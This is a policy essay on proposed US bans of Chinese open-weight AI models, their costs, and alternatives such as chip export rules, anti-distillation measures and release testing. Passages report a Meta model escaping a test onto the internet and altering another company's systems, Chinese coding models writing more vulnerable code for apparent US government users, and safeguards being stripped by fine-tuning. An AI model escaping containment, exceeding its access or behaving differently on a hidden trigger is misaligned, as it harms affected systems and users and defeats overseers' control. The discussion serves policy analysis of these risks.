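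These shares overstate how much customers spend on open models, because cheap models attract heavy use. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs about a tenth as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so a customer who spent the same amount on each would send 91% of their tokens to V4 Flash. OpenRouter's data also omits the many large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Start-ups

A start-up's loss would depend mostly on which model it uses now. Tunguz compared prices in July 2026, assuming nine input tokens for every output token. The median open-weight frontier model cost about 15% less than GPT-5.2, and V4 Flash cost about 90% less.

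Suppose a start-up earns $20,000 a month and does this work with V4 Flash. If a ban forced it to pay the median open price, its model costs would rise from 5% of revenue to more than 42%. A start-up that already paid the median price could move to GPT-5.2 for about 18% more.

The best open substitute for Kimi K3.1 Pro is Amazon's Ergo, and companies that prefer a European developer can use Mistral's Large 4. Ergo beat K3.1 Pro on Amazon's own software tasks but trailed it by about three months on the Artificial Analysis index. Neither result suggests that most coding start-ups would fail for lack of a good enough model. Start-ups that rely on V4 Flash have a harder problem, because they need a substitute that is both good and very cheap. A small American open model or a small closed one might work.

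Suhail Doshi, founder of the start-up Particle, predicted that a ban would mean "hundreds of companies that instantly die", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. DoorDash's answers suggest that switching is often quick, so "instantly" is doubtful, but some companies with thin margins and heavy use would probably close. Fortune (2026) reports that one start-up, Lindy, had entirely replaced Anthropic's tools with DeepSeek's V4 models.

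### Companies that keep their data in-house

A bank or hospital may not want to send confidential records to an outside AI company. With an open model, it can keep the data on its own machines, stay on one version for years and disconnect the system from the internet, as the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* points out.

Ergo can do the same with less hardware. Its 1.1 trillion parameters take up about 550 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so it fits on one eight-accelerator server, while K3.1 Pro needs two. At $3 per accelerator per hour, renting one server would cost about $17,500 a month, half as much as the two for K3.1 Pro. The company would lose any fine-tuning it had done on the Chinese model, and it would have to follow Amazon's acceptable use policy.

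Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a vehicle or rescue drone can't always wait tens of milliseconds for an answer from the cloud. Models for such devices have to be small, and American developers publish small ones too. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. Google has sold versions of Gemini for customers' own data centres since 2025, although Brookings describes closed models as cloud services. A company that can afford one of these versions may not need open weights to keep its data in-house.

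### Security defenders

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter signed by many technology companies, argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed with the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*).

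Their disagreement matters more for deciding whether a developer should publish a dangerous model than for an American ban on models that are already public, because foreign attackers would keep their copies while American defenders who obeyed the law would give theirs up.

Defenders could run Ergo on their own machines or register for the closed developers' most capable cyber models. Neither option would have fully replaced GLM-5.2 for Hugging Face in July, because Ergo didn't exist yet and the closed models Hugging Face tried refused much of the work. A ban on use would also prevent a security company from rehearsing an attack with the DeepSeek models that groups such as Vapor Panda use.

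### Academic researchers

Researchers who want to know how language models work in general can often study an American or European one instead. These are better for some questions. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released its Olmo 3 models with their training data in 2025, so researchers can trace a behaviour back to the text the model learned it from. The largest Olmo 3 model has only 32 billion parameters, which limits what researchers can learn from it about frontier models.

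Research on how DeepSeek's models behave requires their weights. CAISI ran downloaded weights to measure how often the models repeat Chinese government narratives. If a ban on use had no research exemption, universities could not check such findings, including those that officials cite in favour of a ban.

Researchers would also be unable to repeat older experiments on the same model. They could rerun them on Gemma or Ergo, but a different result might come from the change of model rather than a mistake in the original work.

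### Countries without frontier developers

According to Just Security, most governments and universities will never have the resources to build a frontier model. They can adapt an open model to local languages and laws without paying a foreign company for each request.

An American ban wouldn't bind users in other countries. A ministry in Kenya could still download Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, or pay a host in Singapore to run it. The ministry would lose access through American hubs and hosts, and might pay more if fewer companies competed to sell the service. Chinese export controls could do more harm, because they could end the supply of new Chinese models.

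Ergo and Mistral Large 4 are the obvious replacements. Switzerland's public universities have also published Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. It is much smaller than Kimi, so a government may have to choose between better coverage of its language and greater general ability.

Closed American models have been a weaker substitute for open-weight ones since the June directive. A critic quoted by Fortune in August warned that global customers "will plan around that uncertainty" by adopting Chinese or other foreign systems. If the United States also stopped Amazon from publishing its next model, these customers would have even more reason to use Chinese ones.

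### Products built on a restricted model

The form of the ban matters as much as the user group. The table assumes a ban on Chinese models that also covers derivatives.

| Product or use | Ban on government purchases | Ban on hosting | Ban on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb's Qwen assistant | Continues for ordinary customers | Depends on whether the provider supplies the model or only rents out machines | Airbnb must replace it |
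| Anysphere's Composer 2 | Agencies and contractors on covered work must stop using it | Anysphere must rebuild or withdraw it | Customers must stop using it too |
| A hospital's Chinese model on its own servers | Continues, except in federal contract work | Continues | The hospital must replace it |
| Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach | Continues | Continues on its own hardware | Illegal without an exemption |

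A company that only sends questions to a hosted Chinese model can usually connect its software to another model, adjust its instructions and test the results. But Anysphere improved Kimi through further training, and it can't transfer those changes to Ergo because the two models have different weights. It could reuse its training data and tests, but it would have to pay for the training again.

Rules that cover derivatives of Chinese models could also affect companies that think they are using an American product. Brookings says the model Hugging Face used was Nvidia's quantized version of GLM-5.2. A company that got that file from Nvidia would still have a Chinese model under most definitions.

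The House chairmen's proposed ban for federal systems and contracts would include a narrow waiver process, according to Bot Mutiny. A ban on private use would need a similar process, or at least a transition period. A six-month transition would cover DoorDash's longest estimate but might not give Anysphere enough time.

### The July letters and their signatories

The Little Tech Association, a new lobby group, sent the 22 July letter to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. According to Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*, the group asked for strong American open models and continued access to those available worldwide, and argued that banning downloads wouldn't stop Chinese models from spreading. Its director, Harry Godfrey, wanted targeted safeguards. Herald Business, citing Politico,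 reports that senior officials had discussed the issue that week but hadn't seriously considered an outright ban.

The association's founding members and largest funders are Y Combinator, Proton, Replit and Yelp, according to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026). Y Combinator owns shares in start-ups that would have to pay more for models. Replit sells software built on other companies' models, and its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" on suppliers.

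Microsoft published the letter two days later. Nvidia's first version had 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Dell and Hugging Face. By 2 August there were 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although both mostly sell closed models.

Forlini doubts that principle explains all this support. More open models mean more customers for Nvidia's chips, especially if OpenAI and Anthropic start making their own. OpenAI may fear that the government will decide which models companies can offer. Many other signatories also have a business interest in open models. Fireworks, Together AI and Baseten sell hosting for them, and DoorDash uses Chinese ones.

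The arguments may still be right despite these interests, and companies that pay for models are a good source on what a ban would cost them. But the number of signatures on this second letter is weak evidence of support for Chinese models in particular, because the letter never mentions China. It opposes "premature restrictions on open models", which Amazon and Mistral could support even if they would gain customers from a ban on Chinese rivals. SpaceX also signed it, although its Cursor business later considered dropping Chinese models.

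Anthropic didn't sign. On 27 July Amodei called a ban on open models protectionist and ineffective, and asked for tighter chip controls, action against distillation and safety tests for all models. Willison quotes the company as saying it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The Next Web reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed hardest for curbs on Chinese open-weights models. Both could be accurate, since a company can seek curbs short of a ban.

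### Whether delay makes switching more expensive

Garbarino and Moolenaar argue that dependence is itself harmful and that the harm grows every year. Their main example is network equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress provided $1.9 billion to replace it in 2020, far less than the carriers' eligible costs, and didn't cover the rest until December 2024.

The House Homeland Security Committee report gives Chinese DJI drones as a second example. Police, farmers and power companies already relied on them when the government restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025. Republican Senator Tom Cotton has urged the administration to act promptly, noting that price may matter more than capability for many commercial tasks.

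Replacing a model doesn't involve physical work on phone masts, and DoorDash's answers suggest that most uses are much easier to change than a phone network. However, DoorDash's estimates describe one large company in 2026. As companies build more products on Chinese models, the cost of replacing those models could come to resemble Anysphere's.

A company that considers only its own costs will often wait anyway. Suppose switching away from a Chinese model costs $200,000 now or $300,000 in a year, and the model saves the company $100,000 a year. If the company will certainly have to switch next year, waiting costs the same as acting now, because the year's savings offset the higher switching cost. If there is any chance that it won't have to switch, waiting is cheaper on average.

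That is a reason for a rule when other people would bear the consequences of a company's delay. Taxpayers paid to replace the Huawei equipment, and patients would suffer if a hospital's systems failed. The case for forcing an early switch is much weaker for a food delivery company that can change its models at its own expense. Requiring every company to switch now would also make many pay for a replacement they might never have needed.

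### Would a ban concentrate the market?

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) warns that a ban could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenRouter's figures allow a rough test, assuming Chinese models had 45% of the traffic in June, when Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had 33%. If a ban removed the Chinese models and their traffic went to the remaining companies in proportion to their existing shares, the three American companies would have 60%, slightly more than in January.

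This probably overstates the effect on that platform today. Customers who had chosen an open model would be more likely to pick another open model, and Ergo wasn't available in June. Several hosts can also sell the same open model, so they have to compete on price. A ban on all open-weight models would concentrate the market much more, because it would also remove Ergo and Mistral Large 4.

Brookings compares a ban with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices and reduced choice. Prices of AI services might rise less because, unlike a car, another copy of Ergo costs almost nothing to make. American hosts could meet much of the new demand once they had enough servers.

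The chairmen could reply that Chinese competition may reduce choice in the long run. If state support lets Chinese developers charge less than their costs, American companies may stop investing in open models. A ban might then bring in more American developers, although they would need time to train competitive models.

Either way, American users would depend on a few companies that can stop publishing weights at any time. According to Dawn, Meta was once the best-known American advocate of open models but has since stepped back from them. If Amazon did the same after a ban, users could keep Ergo, but they would have to get anything better from Mistral or a closed American developer.

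## Alternatives to a ban

The United States could reduce some of the risks of open-weight models without banning them. It could limit the chips that train Chinese models, test models before release, pursue people who misuse them, or help American developers publish better open models. American developers can also try to stop others from distilling their models. By December 2026, a rule on chips was in force and efforts to prevent distillation had begun, but mandatory testing and large-scale support for American open models were still proposals.

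### Limiting computing power

Since 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send Nvidia's H100 chips to China. Chinese developers could still rent time on the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has restricted such rentals since 19 November.

The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to some data centres outside the United States. Suppliers need the licence if they know that the data centre gives or will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo count too. Systems that only recommend products or content to users are exempt.

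A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

It takes 758 of Nvidia's H100s, or 223 of its newer B300s, to exceed the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

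A developer that stayed under the threshold would struggle to train a flagship model. In the earlier illustration, training Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen took 1.7 × 10^25 operations. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would need about 22 months to perform that many, or perhaps 11 months with 8-bit numbers. But the same number of H200s, which have the same score, could run 47 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The rule therefore restricts training much more than the use of finished models.

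The threshold also applies to "linked" data centres that share their work. Two sites that each rent 400 H100s to Chinese companies exceed the limit if they operate as one system, because their 800 chips are counted together, but not if they operate separately. Now suppose ten Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s at the same site. *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, says the text leaves open whether to count the customers separately or together.

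Chip sellers must find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre's operator won't identify its customers, the bureau presumes that the seller knows of a violation. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a company from a third country that rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese developer. A data centre that later starts serving Chinese companies also needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

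Data centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. According to VOA, the bureau gave the deadline as 17 February 2027 in guidance on 1 December and said it would review requests case by case. AnJie Broad warns that operators must have the licence by then, so a pending application would not be enough.

Developers have some ways around the rule. It covers data centres in every foreign country, including those in Europe, but not those inside the United States. Moonshot could in theory train its next model in Texas, if an American company were willing to rent it the chips. Developers can also use chips already in China, including smuggled ones, or switch to Huawei's.

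A court might also strike down part of the rule. The bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export. It also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether existing law authorises the whole rule. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it.

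The rule burdens many others besides Chinese developers. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company. A Brazilian university with no Chinese connections can't get H100s until its supplier has a licence. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns banks that lend to data centres about possible project delays, lost revenue and less valuable collateral.

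### The reported delays

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that Z.ai and Moonshot both expected delays, citing unnamed people familiar with the two companies. The Business Times carried the report as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

According to these sources, Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. If it lost all its foreign computing power, that gap could grow to a year or more, and Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027.

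Most of this is a forecast. GLM-5.5 was already late before the rule could have had much effect, partly because American developers had made distillation harder, one source said. Moonshot's estimate is based on a complete loss of access, though the bureau may grant some licences. The evidence that the rule has disrupted contracts is firmer. Moonshot reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, though this too comes from press reports the company has not confirmed.

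Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 in late November. It has only 750 billion parameters, but the company claims a new design makes it as good as models three or four times as large. If independent tests support that claim, chip shortages may delay Chinese developers less than the rule's drafters hope.

Kristian Stout, who opposes the chip controls, argues that they buy time at best. His *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) cites a study of a 2007 American export rule aimed at China. Imports of the controlled goods fell at first, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, expects something similar with AI. He told VOA that the gap between American and Chinese models would probably widen soon, while the Chinese industry became less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

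Delaying a model's release can be worthwhile. If Kimi K4 comes out six months late, defenders have six more months to fix the flaws it could exploit. The delay helps only if they use that time, and lawful users would also wait longer for a better open model.

### Measures against distillation

American developers can make it harder to train a competing model on their models' answers. They can verify customers' identities, look for accounts that share payment details or proxy servers, limit accounts that send unusually many questions, and hide the reasoning a model produces before it answers.

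Anthropic first said that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 it raised the count to nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Both figures are Anthropic's own claims about its competitors, and the higher one may partly reflect better detection or a broader definition. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its K3 model and credits changes in the model's design.

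Anthropic's first figure averages about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might produce. A developer that looked only for heavy users would therefore miss most of these accounts, so it also has to detect that thousands of them are linked.

Even 200 million exchanges would be a small part of the text a frontier model learns from. At 1,000 tokens each, they come to 200 billion tokens, or 0.7% of a 30-trillion-token training run. They would matter more in the later stage of training, when developers teach a model to reason, write code and follow instructions. Chan similarly expects anti-distillation measures to slow updates to existing models first, and limits on computing power to slow the next generation.

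The Reuters sources said that such measures had already slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot, and that Moonshot had responded by distilling from Google's and Meta's models. This suggests that one company's defences mostly shift distillation to other companies' models. Resellers also provide a way around the defences, because they hide the real customer's identity.

Tighter checks also affect honest customers, who may have to prove their identity or wait while a company reviews an unusual but legitimate project. Academics in places where the models aren't on sale could lose access. Stout accepts these drawbacks because the company that runs the service can see suspicious behaviour long before a regulator could. He adds that restricting open models to make up for weak account security would protect companies from the results of their own mistakes. That seems right for fraud, but a Chinese developer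 that uses an American open-weight model as the teacher doesn't need an account, so no one can detect the copying by monitoring accounts.

### Testing before release

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the government to require safety tests for any sufficiently powerful model, open or closed. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). MacCarthy also supports mandatory testing and would ban models that fail.

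In August the Trump administration was running a voluntary review of new models that apparently left out open-weight ones. MacCarthy shows why this exclusion is odd with the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a test and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the next version, which would have put that version outside the review.

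A testing law would first have to specify which models to test. The EU uses a training compute threshold, which is easy to apply but can miss an efficiently trained model with strong hacking skills. Congress could combine a compute threshold with a second trigger, such as a high score on a public cyber benchmark, and exempt small developers whose models met neither.

CAISI would be the natural tester, since it helped examine Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights. It could also accredit private laboratories, as long as developers couldn't choose the most lenient one. Testers also need careful supervision. Meta's model escaped because the testing company set up the test incorrectly.

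The same limit on dangerous abilities could apply to open and closed models, but the test would have to differ. The developer of a closed model can rely on safeguards, monitor customers and withdraw the model, so testers should try to get past the safeguards on the service that customers use. For an open-weight model, testers should assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and should measure what the model can do without them.

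Before publishing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become by deliberately training it to perform malicious tasks. It released the original model after finding that the maliciously trained version wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI chose its own standard and had no outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

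Comparing each model with those already available also shifts the standard with every release. If each release is 10% more dangerous than the last, the ninth will be more than twice as dangerous as the first. A fixed limit avoids this, though the government would have to revise it as defences improved.

Suppose the limit for an open-weight model were five complete attacks in ten attempts on AISI's simulated company network. Kimi K3, which succeeded once, would pass. The two best closed models, which succeeded six and seven times with their safeguards off, would fail as open releases, but their developers might still be able to sell them as guarded services. Ten attempts are too few for such a decision, though, because a model with a true success rate of 30% would reach five successes about 15% of the time. With 50 attempts and a limit of 25, the same model would reach the limit in well under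 1% of tests.

Although American law can't prevent Moonshot from publishing a model in Beijing, it could stop American hubs, hosts and businesses from offering or using any model that had failed or skipped the test. MacCarthy would make compliance a condition of access to the American market for every developer. Moonshot would risk losing its agreements with large hosting companies. A developer that cared little about American revenue could still publish, and attackers abroad could download its model. MacCarthy thinks the market-access condition would also give the United States more leverage in talks with China about the most dangerous models.

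Critics say the tests are pointless because users can strip out an open model's safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can do the same to closed models through distillation or fine-tuning. This is a weak reply, since a closed developer can watch for such attempts and block them. A better reply is that testers can remove the safeguards before testing, so that the results don't depend on them.

Testing would delay each release by some weeks. Delays or open-ended discretion could raise the same free-speech problems as any licence to publish. A short wait seems bearable, since Z.ai voluntarily held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August.

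A test of hacking ability would also miss the hidden flaws that people fear in Chinese models. In June 2026 the defence contractor Booz Allen reported that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Testers could look for this by giving a model the same tasks with different descriptions of the user. But they can't try every trigger, so passing the test wouldn't prove that a model had no hidden behaviour.

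### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer can try to make a model that is safe to publish even if users remove its refusals. The most promising method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it.

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested whether filtering training data can keep dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed documents related to biological threats from the data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models knew much less about biological threats than unfiltered models but did as well in other areas. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this text as models whose developers had added safeguards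 after the initial training.

That attack was still cheap. By the usual formula, it took about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100 could perform in about nine hours. At $3 an hour, this would cost about $26, although collecting the right text would take much more effort. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that appeared in their prompts, so an attacker who connected one to a good search tool might not have to retrain it.

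Filtering is likely to work less well against hacking. A model can learn many of the necessary skills from ordinary programming, and material on attacking a system often also explains how to repair it. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training anyway, which may also have made the model less useful to defenders.

Other researchers try to build safeguards that resist later training. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that their method, TAR, withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Later that year Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the attacker's training setup could defeat it. "Unlearning" tries to erase particular knowledge from a finished model. Özcan and colleagues think it's far too early to give up on such methods, though they note that critics have found them either easy to get around or harmful to useful abilities.

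For now, none of these methods would justify publishing a model that could seriously help someone build a biological weapon if the method failed. They are more useful for models near the limit for release, because filtering could bring one below it with few drawbacks. Developers can refuse to filter, but a release test could give them a reason to filter.

### Acting against misuse

Hacking, fraud and developing biological weapons are already crimes, whichever model the offender uses. Prosecutors can therefore charge offenders without deciding whether a model is Chinese or how much of it derives from Kimi, and lawful users keep their access. Prosecutors can also charge people who open fraudulent accounts to distil American models.

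Prosecution works badly against people abroad. The Vapor Panda hackers, for example, are unlikely to stand trial in the United States. Defenders of prosecution can fairly reply that a ban wouldn't reach foreign hackers either. Prosecution also comes after the harm, which matters more for an epidemic than for a stolen credit card, so against mass-casualty attacks it needs to be combined with something that works earlier.

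A law might require companies that sell access to powerful open models to verify large customers, block clearly criminal requests, keep records for a limited time and report serious attacks. Stout thinks these companies can often prevent misuse at the lowest cost. These duties would have to apply to companies that sell a model's answers, since a cloud company that only rents out machines can't see the prompts.

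The volume of requests makes filtering difficult for hosts. At Fireworks' volume of 40 trillion tokens a day and an average of 10,000 tokens per request, a host would receive 4 billion requests a day. A filter that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless requests would raise 400,000 false alarms a day. Hosts would have to look for patterns across many requests and let customers appeal. They would also need an exception for verified defenders, since closed models' filters hindered Hugging Face in July.

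Attackers can avoid the monitoring duty by using a foreign host or their own machines, and a hospital that doesn't want anyone reading its prompts might do the same. The law would still catch some careless criminals, and it would let everyone else keep using the model.

Better defence helps against every attacker, including those who use closed models or no AI at all. Replacing the leaked keys that Vapor Panda used against a Greek government body would have stopped that method, whether or not DeepSeek had published its weights. Özcan and colleagues recommend stronger cybersecurity standards for critical infrastructure, and stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders so that a person with dangerous instructions can't easily buy the material needed to follow them.

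Open models can be part of this defence. Stout points out that a local model could check for phishing or review security logs cheaply, while a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released the systems from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source for similar reasons.

Defence is slow and uneven, however. A large bank can repair a flaw in days, but a small hospital may run old software for years because it can't afford to replace it. Governments could pay for upgrades, starting with the poorest and most important organisations. Attackers would still find some that had fallen behind, which is the best argument for combining faster defence with measures that delay the release of the most capable models.

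### More American open models

Companies would depend less on Chinese models if American ones were equally good, cheap and easy to use. The public computing power and testing facilities that Garbarino and Moolenaar recommend would cost taxpayers money but wouldn't remove anyone's access to a model.

Licences also affect which models companies choose. According to the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, 81% of Chinese open-weight releases with more than 20 billion parameters use the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, compared with 29% of American ones. A start-up may choose Qwen, a Chinese model, because its lawyers can approve the licence quickly.

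The institute also wants American releases to be more regular, so that companies can plan around them. The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including distillation. Competitors that share information about customers or jointly refuse to serve them may otherwise risk a lawsuit. The institute proposes that, in exchange, any laboratory claiming this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed an independent risk evaluation.

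This could solve a problem with defences against distillation. If Anthropic blocks a network of fraudulent accounts, it could warn Google before the people behind the accounts move there. In return, the public would get models it could keep.

Under this exchange, OpenAI and Anthropic might also use their meetings to discuss prices or slow competition, so Congress would have to limit the legal protection to security information and let regulators inspect what they shared. If a laboratory published something too weak to be useful, or repeatedly failed the risk evaluation while keeping its protection, Congress could require it to publish an older or smaller model instead. The Manhattan Institute itself says only a narrow range of models can beat the Chinese alternatives, be safe to publish and not threaten the developers' intellectual property.

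Chinese developers and criminals could also download and learn from any American open-weight model released to replace Chinese ones. They would gain little if it was no more capable than models already public. But an American model has to be about as capable as the best Chinese model to replace it, so each new round of models would need a new evaluation.

More American open models wouldn't fully satisfy people who want to protect American investment, since free American models also compete with paid ones. Stout would treat the complaint about subsidised Chinese models as a trade dispute, in which the accuser must show evidence of underpricing and injury. He doubts the complaint would succeed, because a developer that gives its weights away has no obvious way to recover its losses by raising the price later.

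The table matches each option with the arguments for restriction: dangerous capability, Chinese origin and the protection of American investment.

| Option | Security argument it answers | Who can avoid it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on renting chips | Capability and investment, by delaying future Chinese models | Developers with enough chips in China | Lost business for data centres; later models for lawful users |
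| Measures against distillation | Investment | Developers that use resellers, less guarded services or open models | Identity checks and mistaken blocks |
| Release tests | Capability; origin only if testers also look for hidden flaws | Foreign developers willing to lose American customers | Delayed releases and paid testers |
| Filtering training data | Capability, especially in biology | Developers that refuse; attackers who supply the missing information | Less help for defenders and scientists |
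| Prosecution | Capability, after the harm; investment, where distillation involves fraud | Offenders beyond the reach of American courts | Investigators' time |
| Duties on hosts | Capability | People who use foreign hosts or their own machines | Less privacy and many false alarms |
| Faster defence | Capability, whichever model the attacker uses | Attackers who find a neglected target | Continuous spending |
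| American open models | Origin | Users who still prefer Chinese models | Public money, antitrust risk and more capable models in public |
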